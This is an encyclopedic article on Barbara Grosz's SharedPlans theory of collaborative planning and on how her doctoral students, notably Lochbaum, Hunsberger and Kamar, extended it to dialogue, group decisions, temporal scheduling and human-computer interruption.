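# Barbara Grosz's doctoral students and the spread of her collaboration research

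## Grosz's theory of collaboration and the students she supervised

Barbara Grosz, born in Philadelphia in 1948, is an American computer scientist who worked on two connected problems: how a computer could follow a conversation, and how several agents, human or artificial, can plan and act together. She earned her doctorate at Berkeley in 1977, worked at the research institute SRI International until 1986 and then moved to Harvard, where she is now Higgins Professor of Natural Sciences emerita. Her main contribution to the second problem is SharedPlans, a formal theory that she developed first with Candace Sidner and later with Sarit Kraus. A SharedPlan is the set of beliefs and intentions that the members of a group need, between them, to carry out an action together. Some of her doctoral students at Harvard built directly on the theory, while others worked on language or on related questions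 about groups of agents.

### From repair dialogues to joint plans

The theory of joint action began as a theory of conversation. In the 1970s Grosz collected dialogues in which an expert instructed an apprentice in assembling equipment. The two sat in separate rooms and typed to each other, and the apprentice believed the expert was a computer. In *Smart Enough to Talk With Us?*, the 2018 text of her lifetime achievement lecture to the Association for Computational Linguistics, Grosz describes what struck her in the transcripts. An expert would first tell the apprentice to assemble an air compressor. Half an hour later, though neither had mentioned the compressor since, the expert would type "Plug it in", and the apprentice knew at once what "it" was.

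A rule that ties a pronoun to the last suitable noun cannot explain this. Grosz explained it by proposing that the conversation had the same structure as the task. Talk about each step formed its own segment, and when the step was finished its objects dropped out of attention, so only the compressor remained at the end. In 1986 she and Sidner extended the idea from task dialogues to discourse in general. In their account, each segment has a discourse segment purpose, which is the intention that leads a speaker to begin the segment and that the speaker wants the listener to recognise.

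They then needed a way to represent those purposes, but the planning methods in artificial intelligence at the time dealt with a single agent. Martha Pollack had carefully defined such an agent's plan. As *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) summarises her definition, an agent with a plan to do some action believes that certain smaller actions would amount to doing it, believes it can perform each of them, intends to perform each of them, and intends to do the whole by doing the parts.

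Two people could each have a plan of this kind, one for lifting the left end of a piano and one for lifting the right, without either plan referring to the other person. Neither would need to know that the other is about to lift, or care whether the other succeeds. Having the first person intend the second person's lifting would not solve this, because nobody can intend to perform someone else's action. Grosz and Sidner concluded that no combination of single-agent plans could account for collaboration, and in 1990 they published a definition of a plan that two agents hold together. According to Grosz, several planning researchers told them to think harder, and some of those researchers later produced their own models of teamwork.

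### The five requirements

Grosz reduces the theory to five requirements in the text of her 2017 lecture, published in 2018. For example, two neighbours, Ruth and Sam, might agree to move a piano from an upstairs flat to a van.

1. Each member commits to the group's doing the whole job. If Sam lacks this commitment, he may put his end down on the landing and go to lunch, or find out that the van has broken down and not bother to tell Ruth.
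2. The members agree on a way of doing it, at least in outline. Otherwise Ruth may be tilting the piano for the stairs while Sam steers it towards the lift.
3. They agree on who does what, and take account of what each is able to do. Without such agreement both may go to the top end, or the weight may fall on the one with the bad back.
4. Each commits to the tasks that fall to him or her. Sam may accept that fetching the straps is his job and still make no plan to fetch them.
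5. Each commits to the others' success. Ruth could otherwise carry her own end faultlessly and look on while Sam loses his grip.

The commitments in this list become intentions in the formal theory, and the agreements become mutual beliefs. Grosz defends each requirement by describing how a team can fail without it. Two people who satisfy only three of the five may still get a piano downstairs by luck, or because nothing happens to test them. Grosz and Kraus therefore present the model as normative, a specification for building agents that collaborate rationally, rather than as a complete description of how people behave.

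### Recipes, intentions and mutual belief

The outline in the second requirement is a recipe, which is a known way of doing an action, given as a set of smaller actions and constraints on them. Grosz and Kraus write a recipe for an action α as R_α = {β_i, ρ_j}, where the β_i are the smaller actions and the ρ_j the constraints. Doing all the β_i while respecting the ρ_j counts as doing α. For the piano, the β_i might be strapping it to a trolley, rolling it to the stairs and carrying it down, and one ρ_j would be that the strapping comes before the rolling. A smaller action may need its own recipe, so a complete plan forms a tree. The tips of its branches are basic actions, which an agent can simply perform when circumstances allow. Each basic action belongs to one agent, so even a group's plan consists of individual actions at its lowest level.

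Grosz and Kraus distinguish an "intention to" from an "intention that," two attitudes that ordinary English tends to conflate. An agent with an "intention to" intends to perform an action itself. It must believe that it can perform the action, and it is committed to working out how to do it and eventually doing it. An agent with an "intention that" intends that something come about, such as a partner's success. This does not by itself commit the agent to planning, but it can lead the agent to form a new "intention to," for instance when the partner needs help. Both kinds of intention commit the agent not to adopt conflicting intentions.

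In their own example, Kate and Dan are making dinner. Kate will make the appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together. Kate intends to make the appetizer, and she also intends that Dan be able to make the lasagna, though she doesn't need to know how he makes it. If both dishes call for the same pan at the same time, she cannot just take it, because that would conflict with her intention that Dan be able to make the lasagna. This second kind of intention constrains her in a way that two separate individual plans would not, without requiring her to intend an action of Dan's.

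Grosz and Kraus concede that their definition is too strong because it requires an agent to be certain that it can do whatever it intends to do. People often intend things while doubting that they will succeed. Grosz and Kraus write that a probability threshold would be more realistic, but that they had found no suitable computational model for it. From the link between intention and ability, Grosz derives the rule that conversational software must not commit to a task it knows it cannot perform. She observed in 2018 that few systems followed this rule.

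A mutual belief is a belief that all members hold, believe the others hold, and so on. If Ruth and Sam both favour the stairs but Ruth suspects that Sam expects her to take the lift, she will hesitate. Each must therefore also believe that the other favours the stairs, and that the other believes this of them.

People seldom have all of this in place when they start. A SharedPlan is partial when some of the required beliefs or intentions are missing. If Kate has decided to make mushroom puffs but hasn't found a recipe, her part of the plan includes an intention to find one. A plan can also become less complete over time, as when someone turns out to be unable to do an assigned task and the group has to replan. The 1990 version of the theory mentioned partial SharedPlans but did not specify them in detail. It also assumed that every joint action breaks down directly into individual ones, which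 rules out making a dessert together as part of making a dinner together, and it did not properly account for commitment to a partner's success. Grosz and Kraus wrote the 1996 version to remove these limits, and extended the theory from two agents to any number.

Grosz and Kraus's definitions of collaboration use only the beliefs and intentions of individuals. The philosopher John Searle had argued that collective action involves "we-intentions", which cannot be reduced to what each person intends singly. Grosz and Kraus replied that a mental state belonging to the group itself is philosophically doubtful and would seem to require that any agents who might ever work together be designed together. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque offered a rival account of teamwork based on a joint commitment, which requires a member who privately learns that the goal has been reached or is hopeless to tell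 the others. Grosz and Kraus called their own model more general than an early version of this account, although in 2018 Grosz wrote that the alternatives differ in their details and share similar types of principles.

### The doctoral students

In her curriculum vitae of August 2024, Grosz lists twelve doctoral advisees at Harvard.

| Name | Year | Subject of the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Ehud Reiter | 1990 | Generating appropriate descriptions of objects |
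| Cecile Balkanski | 1993 | Actions, beliefs and intentions in clauses of purpose and means |
| Karen Lochbaum | 1994 | Collaborative plans as the intentional structure of discourse |
| Christine Nakatani | 1997 | The function of intonational prominence in speech |
| Luke Hunsberger | 2002 | Group decisions and reasoning about time |
| Timothy Rauenbusch | 2004 | Measuring the information teams transmit to reach decisions |
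| Jill Nickerson | 2005 | Specifying references in multilingual documents |
| Philip Hendrix | 2009 | Learning and deciding with reputation information |
| Ece Kamar | 2010 | Reasoning under uncertainty in human-computer teamwork |
| Dimitrios Antos | 2012 | Emotion-inspired mechanisms for agents |
| Ofra Amir | 2017 | Information sharing in loosely coupled teamwork |
| Sebastian Gehrmann | 2020 | Human-AI collaboration in generating text |

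The theses of Reiter, Balkanski, Nakatani and Nickerson are about language. Those of Hunsberger, Rauenbusch, Hendrix, Kamar, Antos and Amir are about agents that decide, communicate or work together. Amir's title refers to loosely coupled teamwork, in which members work mostly apart and know little of each other's detailed plans. The division is not clean, and Lochbaum and Gehrmann worked on both subjects. Grosz and Kraus in turn drew on her student Balkanski for the ways the parts of a complex task relate to each other, such as one after another or in parallel, which Pollack's definition had not covered. Grosz was not always the only supervisor. Antos (2012) lists Avi Pfeffer alongside her on his résumé, and Alexander Rush advised Gehrmann jointly with her.

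Rauenbusch built explicitly on SharedPlans. He and Grosz treated a team's planning as a search through possible choices of recipe and of who does what, within the theory's constraints on the members' mental states. His thesis work on communication overhead led to a paper with Stuart Shieber and Grosz at ICAPS's *Workshop on Multiagent Planning and Scheduling* (2005), which compares five kinds of auction for finding the team member best suited to a task. Communication is measured by entropy, the minimum average length of a message under any encoding. With sixty agents, each placing one of 32 equally likely values on the task, a sealed-bid auction takes five bits per agent, while a Dutch auction, in which the price starts high and falls, takes about one. The Dutch auction needs so little because the chance that at least one of the sixty holds the top value is about 85%, so the falling price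 usually finds a winner in the first round. The sealed-bid auction needs the least communication for small problems, and no auction is best in every case.

Hendrix studied how agents choose a partner before making any joint plan. In *Efficiently Determining the Appropriate Mix of Personal Interaction and Reputation Information*, Reches, Hendrix and colleagues (2008) gave agents a statistical method for deciding how much to find out about a potential partner, and whether to pay for gossip, a central reputation record or more direct dealings. The method significantly raised the agents' overall utility in tests on choosing restaurants and on simulated business ventures.

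In *Deploying Affect-Inspired Mechanisms to Enhance Agent Decision-Making and Communication*, Antos (2012) had agents reorder their goals by rules modelled on what emotions do for people. He also had agents in groups send each other emotion-like signals, which improved performance as much as broadcasting their entire private state did. In a negotiation study, people judged virtual agents more trustworthy when the agents' displayed emotions matched their bargaining strategy.

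Gehrmann (2020), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Natural Language Generation with Interpretable Neural Networks*, argues that programs that write text should be team members, not autonomous agents. He says people must be able to understand and change how the program reaches its output, and he built a summariser that shows users which parts of a document it has selected and lets them select others. He cites Grosz's 1996 case for computers as problem-solving partners, so his general aim can be traced to her work. However, his two conditions, that a model be interpretable and controllable, are not among the five requirements of a SharedPlan.

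Martha Pollack, whom biographical listings often include among Grosz's students, submitted her doctoral thesis, *Inferring Domain Plans in Question-Answering* (Pollack, 1986), to the University of Pennsylvania. Grosz lists her under committees outside Harvard, with the note "effectively co-advisor". Pollack's place in the history of SharedPlans rests at least as much on her definition of an individual plan, which Grosz and Sidner adopted, as on Grosz's part in advising her. Steven Salzberg, who also appears in such listings, took his doctorate at Harvard in 1989, but Grosz records only that she sat on his committee. She also lists eleven postdoctoral fellows, from Charles Ortiz in 1996 to Sarah Keren in 2018, including Kobi Gal, who published with Kamar, and Roni Stern, who published with Amir.

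### Three uses of the theory

The theses build on SharedPlans in different ways. Grosz and Kraus offered their definitions as a guide to what an agent must be able to do and what it must find out or communicate. They never intended programmers to run the definitions directly, for example by giving them to a theorem prover. Grosz later distinguished three ways of using such a theory.

Grosz's theory of collaboration can be used to generate the specification of a system, or part of one. Her example is Kamar's doctoral research on when a computer should interrupt a person. The theory can also guide design more loosely, as it did for interfaces that support students in exploratory learning software. It can also provide a framework for analysing behaviour before a system is designed, or for judging how well a system performs afterwards.

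There is a practical reason for the looser uses. Lochbaum's method of interpreting dialogue needed detailed knowledge of plans and recipes, which Grosz notes dialogue systems typically lack. Such knowledge is also lacking in the care of children with complex medical conditions, where 12 to 15 providers may treat one child, nobody is in charge, and each provider knows little about the others' plans. Grosz places the health care research, which became the subject of Amir's thesis, under the second and third uses. She and her colleagues treated the requirements of a SharedPlan as a list of what such a team needs, and asked how a computer could support each one.

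## Lochbaum and Hunsberger: shared plans in conversation and group decisions

Karen Lochbaum and Luke Hunsberger each worked on a process that the theory of SharedPlans called for but did not explain. Grosz and Sidner held that a listener must recognise the purpose of each segment of a conversation, but they gave no full procedure for doing so. Lochbaum's 1994 thesis offered a procedure for the listener. Grosz and Kraus required the members of a group to commit to making certain decisions together, but did not specify how the group should make them, and Hunsberger's 2002 thesis offered procedures for this.

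### A plan behind each stretch of talk

Lochbaum, in *A Collaborative Planning Model of Intentional Structure* (1998), attached a SharedPlan to every segment of a conversation. The discourse segment purpose is then the intention, held by whoever opens the segment, that the speakers complete that plan. In her notation it is

Int.Th(ICP, FSP({ICP, OCP}, β)).

Here ICP is the person who opens the segment, OCP is the other participant, and β is the action they will work on together. FSP stands for a full SharedPlan, one with nothing missing, and Int.Th stands for an intention that something come about. In one of Grosz's repair dialogues, the apprentice reports finding a belt at the back of the compressor and asks whether it belongs there. In Lochbaum's analysis, he opens a segment by saying this, and he intends that he and the expert form a full SharedPlan for removing the belt.

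One plan is subsidiary to another if completing it would supply a belief or intention that the other plan needs. Lochbaum used this relation to trace different kinds of digression to different parts of the definition of a SharedPlan. People discuss a subtask because a full SharedPlan includes a plan for every step. They stop to fix a problem because whoever does a step must be able to meet the recipe's constraints. They ask how to proceed because they need a mutual belief about the recipe.

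They also ask which object to use, because an agent can't act on something it can't identify. Lochbaum added this condition to the formal theory and made it depend on the agent's purpose. For example, two people diverting network traffic from one computer to another must agree on which computer will receive it. A colleague who needs a name such as "node41" can't use the description "the node with the lightest traffic", even if it is true.

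The listener in Lochbaum's model keeps a stack of unfinished plans, with the one under discussion on top, and considers three questions about each utterance.

1. Does it open a new segment? Suppose the speaker lets it be known that she wants something done, and the listener believes she thinks the two of them can do it together. By default, he infers that she intends them to form a SharedPlan for it. He then looks for a plan on the stack that the new plan would help to complete. If there is none, he treats the new segment as an interruption.
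2. Does it complete the current segment? A phrase such as "but anyway" may signal this. If the listener agrees that the plan now has everything it needs, he takes it off the stack.
3. Does it contribute to the current segment? This is the default when the other two answers are no, and the listener still has to work out what the contribution is.

Lochbaum gave an algorithm for working out what an utterance contributes when it mentions an action. It picks a recipe for the current task from those the listener knows and looks for a step that matches the action. It then checks that the recipe's constraints are compatible with everything the speakers have already settled. If either check fails, it tries another recipe. If every recipe fails, the two people's beliefs differ somewhere, and they need to talk about it.

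### "I can't fit a new ic below it"

Lochbaum tested her analysis on dialogues from earlier papers so that readers could compare the theories. In one of them, a user is editing a network of concepts on a screen. She asks the system to show the concept "employee", and it does. Then she types "I can't fit a new ic below it" and asks the system to move "employee" up. An "ic" is an individual concept, here an entry for one employee.

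Suppose the system first guesses that the user wants to delete something from the network. The recipe for deleting has no step resembling fitting, so the algorithm abandons it and tries the recipe for adding data. That recipe's two steps are to display a piece of the network and then put the new data at some location on the screen. "Fit" matches "put". The recipe also requires enough free space at the location, a constraint the user cannot satisfy. The system can now explain why she has opened a new segment. The segment's purpose is a SharedPlan to free up space below "employee", and that plan is subsidiary to the plan for modifying the network because it would satisfy the constraint.

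The new plan goes on top of the stack, so the system interprets the request to move the concept as a way of making space. Without the new segment, it would look for "move the concept up" among the steps of editing a network, fail to find it, and perhaps tell the user she was mistaken about how to edit. If it recognised a new segment but missed the link to the larger task, it might clear the screen, which would make space but hide the employee concept that the user needs to see in order to add to it.

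Diane Litman and James Allen had analysed the same exchange in the 1980s. They used domain plans to represent the task and discourse plans to represent what an utterance does to a task plan, such as continuing, clarifying or correcting it. In their analysis, "I can't fit a new ic below it" corrects the plan for adding data by inserting an unspecified new step, which the request to move the concept then identifies. Lochbaum objected that this analysis links each utterance to an earlier one and never treats the exchange about space as a unit with its own purpose.

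The objection is fair as a point about structure, but it may not make a practical difference in this example. Litman and Allen's representation also records that the new step makes the fitting possible, so a system built on it could presumably move the concept up as well. Lochbaum implemented her model, but in her article she argues from worked examples and reports no measured comparison of the two approaches.

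Lochbaum acknowledged that much remained to do. Her algorithm handles utterances about a single action. It does not cover warnings or sentences that relate two actions, such as "To reset the printer, flip the switch", a type Balkanski had studied in her thesis. The rule for recognising a new segment works only if the speaker names the desired action or result at the start. When the algorithm fails to explain an action, her program prints the recipe it tried and the reason for the failure, but she left the negotiation that should follow to future work. Her method also needs detailed recipes, and Grosz pointed out in 2018 that most dialogue systems lack them.

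### Collagen

Sidner and Charles Rich later turned Lochbaum's model into a software toolkit called Collagen, short for "collaborative agent", at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories. Developers use it to add a helper to an existing program. The user and the helper can both operate the program, see what the other does in it, and communicate with each other. *COLLAGEN* (Rich, Sidner and Lesh, 2000) describes prototypes that help people program a video recorder, run a simulated gas turbine and set a home thermostat.

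Collagen keeps a stack of goals and, for each goal, a tree representing its partial SharedPlan. It uses Lochbaum's three questions to classify every utterance and action in the program, and updates the stack and trees. It also uses the same information to decide what to do next, which Lochbaum had only sketched. It lists useful utterances and actions based on what the plan still lacks. When a user of the video recorder says that she wants to record a programme, the helper displays the recording schedule. The plan still lacks the name of the programme, so the helper asks for it.

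The developer has to write the recipes for each application by hand. This avoids the shortage of recipe knowledge by limiting the helper to tasks that someone has already mapped in detail. Some prototypes also avoid having to understand free text by letting the user choose from a menu of sentences that Collagen generates from its list. Rich and colleagues describe the toolkit as an incomplete implementation of the theory, and it handles only two participants.

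Users of early versions had to announce each goal before acting on it, for instance by saying "Let's read a message" before opening one. Lesh, Rich and Sidner (1998), in *Using Plan Recognition in Human-Computer Collaboration*, reduced this burden by having the helper infer goals from actions. Their algorithm could chain several recipes together to connect a click to a distant goal, whereas Lochbaum's had matched an action only to a step one level down.

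Such searches can become too large to complete, so Lesh and colleagues had the algorithm start from the current goal and extend the existing plan only as far as needed to explain the action. If ambiguity remained, the helper asked the user what they were doing. For example, a user who has just read a message from Chuck and begins writing to Dan might be reacting to Chuck's message or starting something new.

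They tested the method on 100 randomly generated email tasks, using a library of 31 recipes and a simulated user. Plan recognition reduced the number of goals the simulated user had to announce from an average of 4.4 per task to none, but the user had to answer an average of 1.2 questions instead. The average rose to 2.6 questions when the helper asked after a single unexplained action. It fell to 0.83 when the helper waited for three, but for more of the task the helper had not identified what the user was doing.

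The drop from 4.4 to 1.2 is large, but it compares a user who must announce everything with one who volunteers nothing. The simulated user also could not misunderstand a question or resent being interrupted. Lesh and colleagues called the results preliminary and warned that performance depends heavily on the domain and on how its recipes are organised.

### How a group makes up its mind

Hunsberger and Massimo Zancanaro, a researcher at the Italian institute ITC-irst, designed a single voting procedure that a group can use to adopt a SharedPlan and then to settle whatever is still missing from it, such as the recipe or who does what. *A Mechanism for Group Decision Making in Collaborative Activity* (Hunsberger and Zancanaro, 2000) describes the procedure. One member makes a proposal and sets a voting period, the other members declare that they accept or reject it, and the proposer announces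 the result. The group adopts the proposal if everyone accepts.

Hunsberger and Zancanaro specified what each vote commits the voter to, because counting votes does not by itself change what anybody intends. They borrowed an idea from Searle, whose "we-intentions" Grosz and Kraus had rejected. The idea is that, under suitable rules, one act counts as another. In chess, for example, moving a knight onto an opponent's bishop counts as capturing it. A vote to adopt a joint plan counts as a statement that, if the group accepts the proposal, the voter will intend that the group do the action. A vote to give Bob a task counts as a statement that Bob is able to do it, and Bob's own vote also commits him to doing it if the proposal passes.

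Once the proposer announces that everyone has accepted, these conditional commitments take effect. Hunsberger and Zancanaro state as a theorem that when a group decides in this way to adopt a minimal SharedPlan, it has adopted that plan. The voting procedure is itself a complete SharedPlan, fixed in advance, so the group doesn't have to choose a procedure first. The theorem assumes that members report their beliefs and intentions truthfully and that every declaration immediately becomes a mutual belief, so it doesn't cover a group with a dishonest member or an unreliable connection.

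In *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity* (2006), Grosz and Hunsberger extended the account from voting to any procedure a group uses to make decisions. Their central rule is that members may change their intentions about the group's activity only in accordance with a group decision. Without this rule, one member might come to intend "that we make dinner at Martha's house" while another comes to intend "that we make dinner at Larry's house". Each kind of decision obliges the members to update their intentions in a particular way.

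| Decision by the group | What the members must do |
|---|---|
| Work together on an action | Each intends that the group do it |
| Settle a detail, such as the place | Each adds the detail to that intention |
| Use a particular recipe | Each intends that some member or subgroup do each step |
| Give a step to one member | That member intends to do it, and the others intend that the member be able to |
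| Give a step to a subgroup | Those in the subgroup intend that they do it together, and the others intend that they be able to |

The rule doesn't cover how a member carries out an individual task. If the group asks someone to buy the food, that person can choose between the farmer's market and the grocery store without a vote.

Grosz and Hunsberger also used the rule to answer philosophers who hold that joint action needs a special kind of intention. Searle had imagined business school graduates who all believe that pursuing their own interests will help humanity. In one version they each do so without an agreement, and in another they first make a pact to help humanity by pursuing their own interests. He argued that ordinary intentions cannot capture the difference. Grosz and Hunsberger replied that only the graduates with a pact each intend "that we help humanity" and are obliged to make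 any change to this intention together.

This distinguishes the two cases without a new kind of intention. A defender of Searle might answer that the collective element has merely moved into the rule about changing intentions. Grosz and Hunsberger would accept much of that, since they argue that group and individual activity differ most in how intentions change. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert considers it essential that a group can share an intention even if no member personally intends to act on it. Grosz and Hunsberger chose not to model this feature, whose merit they thought debatable.

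### Whether to join

Before any of this, each agent has to decide whether to take part. Agents may have other commitments, which they may not want to reveal, and nobody knows everyone's schedule. In *A Combinatorial Auction for Collaborative Planning*, Hunsberger and Grosz (2000) proposed that agents make this decision through bidding. Rauenbusch's auctions, described earlier, were used to find the best member for one task, whereas participants in a combinatorial auction can bid on any combination of items.

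The items being auctioned are roles, which are bundles of subtasks that the same agent must do. In their example, a group considers laying a pipeline for a fixed payment. The recipe has seven subtasks grouped into four roles. One agent offers to be both welder and grass planter for $300 if the whole job takes place between 3:30 and 7:30 p.m. and the agent can prepare the pipe before 4:00. These conditions protect the agent's other appointments without disclosing them. If the group has several recipes, it holds a separate auction for each. The algorithm then searches for the cheapest set of bids that covers every role exactly once with compatible time limits. If the total is less than the payment, the group can profit from the job.

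In their experiments, grouping subtasks into roles improved performance significantly. When bids contained more time limits, a solution was less likely to exist and the best solution cost more, but when a solution did exist, the algorithm found the best one faster.

### Temporal decoupling

Agents who have joined a plan still have to coordinate its timing. Suppose Ana must finish her task before Ben starts his, and both events must fall within the same hour. If A is the minute Ana finishes and B is the minute Ben starts, then 0 ≤ A ≤ B ≤ 60. With only these constraints, they can't safely choose their times without consulting each other. Ana might pick 40 and Ben 35, in which case Ben would start before Ana finished.

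Temporal decoupling means adding time constraints so that each agent can schedule its own tasks without consulting the others. Here two constraints are enough:

A ≤ 30 and B ≥ 30.

Together they guarantee that A ≤ B, whatever times Ana and Ben choose within their own limits. But they also rule out some valid schedules. For example, Ana can no longer finish at minute 40 with Ben starting at 45. If every permitted pair of times counts equally, dividing the hour at minute 30 removes half of the original possibilities, and dividing it anywhere else removes more.

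Hunsberger's (2003) *Distributing the Control of a Temporal Network among Multiple Agents* illustrates the method with an example of the same form. He represents a schedule as a Simple Temporal Network, a set of time points with constraints of the form t_j − t_i ≤ δ, meaning that one event happens at most δ after another. His algorithm looks for constraints that tie one agent's events to another's and replaces them with constraints that tie each event to the clock, as with Ana and Ben.

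The algorithm can decouple any network that has at least one solution, however the agents divide the events among themselves. A decoupling always exists in such a network because the agents could fix a single timetable that works, but a decoupling is more useful if it leaves them some freedom. In his thesis, Hunsberger showed how to find a decoupling in which loosening any of the constraints would destroy the agents' independence. He had introduced the problem in 2002 with a family of algorithms, proved that they always find a correct decoupling if there is one, and compared the performance of several versions.

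The 2003 paper adds a looser form in which one agent remains dependent on the rest. If Ben agrees to be the dependent agent, Ana can finish at any point in the hour, and Ben must not commit to a start time that would restrict her. Once she settles on minute 40, he can choose to start at minute 45. This makes the lost schedule possible again, but Ben has to know what Ana has decided. Hunsberger presents theorems for this version but no experiments.

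Boerkoel and Durfee (2013), in *Decoupling the Multiagent Disjunctive Temporal Problem*, extended the approach to schedules that include choices between alternative constraints. Decoupling was sometimes orders of magnitude faster than computing every possible joint schedule, and its advantage grew as the agents' schedules became more interconnected. How much flexibility the agents gave up to act independently also depended on how closely their schedules were connected.

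Hunsberger's research moved away from collaboration. *Luke Hunsberger's Publications and Tutorials* lists 29 publications from 2014 to 2025. Judging by their titles, all 29 concern temporal networks or reasoning about time, and none is about group decisions or joint plans. Many deal with networks in which some durations are outside the agent's control, and the two from 2025 are about faster ways to check and execute such networks. The most recent title about intentions is from 2013, and the most recent about scheduling for several agents is from 2009.

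## Kamar: when a computer should speak up, help or hand over a task

In SharedPlans, partners commit to each other's success, but an agent that stops to help spends time and resources, may miss the chance to do something else, and may oblige its partners to change their plans. Ece Kamar, who completed her doctorate with Grosz in 2010, studied how a computer can determine whether the benefit of helping outweighs these drawbacks. Her thesis, *Reasoning Effectively Under Uncertainty for Human-Computer Teamwork*, covers teams of computer agents as well as teams that include people.

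Kamar, Gal and Grosz (2009) point out in *Incorporating Helpful Behavior into Collaborative Planning* that Grosz and Kraus's axioms about helping already include the benefit to the group and the cost to the helper. But the axioms don't account for uncertainty about the world or about what a partner can do, and they come with no method for applying them. Such uncertainty is hard to avoid because a SharedPlan lets each member keep the details of its own tasks to itself.

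### Guessing a partner's recipe

In Kamar's running example, Alice is cooking the entrée for a dinner party and Bob is making an appetizer. Alice learns that a guest is allergic to mushrooms. Bob may be stuffing mushrooms or making a salad, and if Alice goes to find him, her own dish may spoil.

Kamar represents Alice's beliefs about the dinner with a Probabilistic Recipe Tree. At each branching point, the tree splits either into steps, all of which the cooks must do, or into alternative recipes, each with a probability. In one such tree, the appetizer and the entrée each have three alternatives, so the tree covers nine possible dinners. Mushroom puffs have a probability of 0.7 as the appetizer, and the probability of mushroom puffs followed by chicken with tomato sauce is 0.35.

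Alice could list nine dinners, but ten dishes with three possible recipes each would make 59,049 combinations, while the tree would need only thirty branches. The tree is smaller because it treats the choice for each dish as independent of the others, which may not be true of real cooks.

The agent uses the tree to estimate how likely the plan is to succeed and what it will cost. Where every step is necessary, it multiplies the steps' chances of success and adds their costs. Where the branches are alternatives, it averages them according to their probabilities. To decide whether to pass on some news, it evaluates the group's plan twice, once with the recipes it expects its partner to use now and once with the recipes it expects the partner to choose after hearing the news. It speaks if

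expected value with the news − expected value without it > cost of communicating.

Suppose an agent learns that a road is blocked. A warning will save its partner 20 minutes if the partner planned to use that road, and no time otherwise. Interrupting is as bad as losing 4 minutes. If the probability that the partner planned to use the road is 0.3, the expected net gain is 0.3 × 20 − 4 = 2 minutes, so the agent speaks. At a probability of 0.1, the expected net gain is 0.1 × 20 − 4 = −2 minutes, so it stays silent. The break-even probability is 0.2. By contrast, Cohen and Levesque require an agent to report a hopeless goal however burdensome the message is.

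The same comparison applies to practical help and to asking questions. Bob should go out to buy tomatoes for Alice's sauce only if the likely benefit to the dinner outweighs the drawbacks of the trip. An agent deciding whether to ask a question considers each answer it might receive, works out how that answer would change its recipe, and weights the gain by the probability of that answer. If the agent overestimates how much the world is changing, it keeps asking needlessly, and if it underestimates the change, it doesn't ask when it should.

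Kamar and her colleagues assume that agents tell the truth, agree on how to measure the group's success, and have estimates of every action's cost and chance of success. In the 1990s, Milind Tambe's STEAM system, which drew on SharedPlans, had already weighed the cost of sending a message to a whole team, but it had to build a new decision tree for each message it might send.

### Simulated partners

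Kamar and colleagues tested the rules in Colored Trails, a board game for research on decision-making. Players cross a board of coloured squares towards their goals and give up a chip of the matching colour for each move. In this version some squares could become traps, which only one player, the observer, could see. Neither player necessarily knew which chips the other held. Reaching the main goal earned 100 points and each smaller goal 10. The results are average scores over 500 games.

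When the observer knew its partner's chips, it scored better by using the rule to decide whether to give a chip away than by never giving one or giving one at random. When the observer was uncertain about the chips, the rule did no better than never helping, except at one of the costs tested. For messages about traps, the rules for informing and asking matched or beat the fixed policies of always informing and never communicating. Informing worked best when the observer had a good model of its partner, and asking did well when traps moved often.

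According to the paper's abstract, the new method outperformed purely axiomatic rules "in all cases", but the results include ties. Always informing and never communicating are also cruder than the SharedPlans axioms, which consider cost. The simulations support weighing each message over following a fixed rule, but they do not compare Kamar's method with a full implementation of the original theory.

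### When people accept an interruption

A person and a computer may value the same interruption differently. Kamar, Gal and Grosz (2009) studied this difference in *Modeling User Perception of Interaction Opportunities for Effective Teamwork*, using a game for one person and one computer agent. Each player chased a moving goal on a board of 36 squares for ten rounds and earned 10 points for every catch. The person could see both goals, but the agent could see its own only at the start. The agent could interrupt the person once per game to ask where its goal was. If the person agreed, the agent learned the location and both players lost a turn.

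The players shared a combined score, so a rational person would accept an interruption whenever the agent's expected gain exceeded the person's expected loss. Because the two tasks were otherwise separate, Kamar and her colleagues could calculate the net benefit efficiently by solving each player's task with and without the interruption and adding the two differences.

Twenty-six people played 25 to 35 games each, 768 in all, and their pay rose with their total performance. The researchers varied the value of the interruption and the round in which it came. They told the players that their partner was a computer in 540 games and a person in 228, although it was always a computer. The table gives the share of interruptions that people accepted.

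| Change in expected joint score | "Computer", round 3 | Round 5 | Round 7 | "Person", round 3 | Round 5 | Round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 16% | 16% | 41% | 0% | 11% | 44% |
| +1.0 | 27% | 70% | 81% | 72% | 94% | 100% |
| +3.5 | 91% | 97% | 79% | 91% | 94% | 88% |
| +6.0 | 91% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 88% | 100% |

People mostly recognised when an interruption had a large benefit, whether they thought a person or a computer was asking. When the benefit was small, their choices departed from the calculation. In round 3 they accepted 72% of slightly useful interruptions when they thought a person was asking, but only 27% when they thought it was a computer.

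Late in the game, people accepted more interruptions of both kinds, including over 40% of the harmful ones in round 7. The researchers had expected them to judge better by then, because there was less left to work out. People probably accepted more because an interruption set back their own task less at that stage. The effect on the person's own task predicted acceptance better than the effect on the agent's task did, though the relationship was modest (R² = 0.19). People thus gave extra weight to their own part of the work even though only the combined score counted. Kamar and her colleagues suggested that the players distrusted computers or overvalued the task assigned to them, but the experiment can't separate these explanations, and only 26 people played.

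Kamar, Gal and Grosz (2013), in *Modeling Information Exchange Opportunities for Effective Human-Computer Teamwork*, reanalysed the same games. They extended the calculation to a wider class of problems in which partners work separately and interact only occasionally. They also trained programs to predict which interruptions people would accept. Always guessing the more common response was right 71% of the time. Accuracy rose to 82% when they predicted acceptance whenever the calculated benefit was positive. The best single learned model reached 85%, and a mixture of general and personal models reached 88%.

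### Grosz and Horvitz

Kamar told Halmi, in *Role Models in AI*, that Grosz was her biggest mentor and role model, and that their work together had drawn her further into human-machine collaboration. In an interview with Microsoft Research (2018), she quoted Grosz's remark that "We already know how to replicate human intelligence: we have babies." Grosz meant that AI should improve human intelligence instead of copying it.

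In the same interview Kamar recalled that, early in her doctorate, she read many papers by Eric Horvitz and his team at Microsoft. The papers led her to internships there in 2007 and 2008 and then to a job in his field. Horvitz had built models that predict how people will react to a notification, so that a computer can delay it until a better moment. Kamar and her co-authors objected in 2013 that this approach leaves out how the interruption might help the computer's own task. Their calculation accounts for the user's attention, as Horvitz's models do, and also for the shared goal that is central to Grosz's theory.

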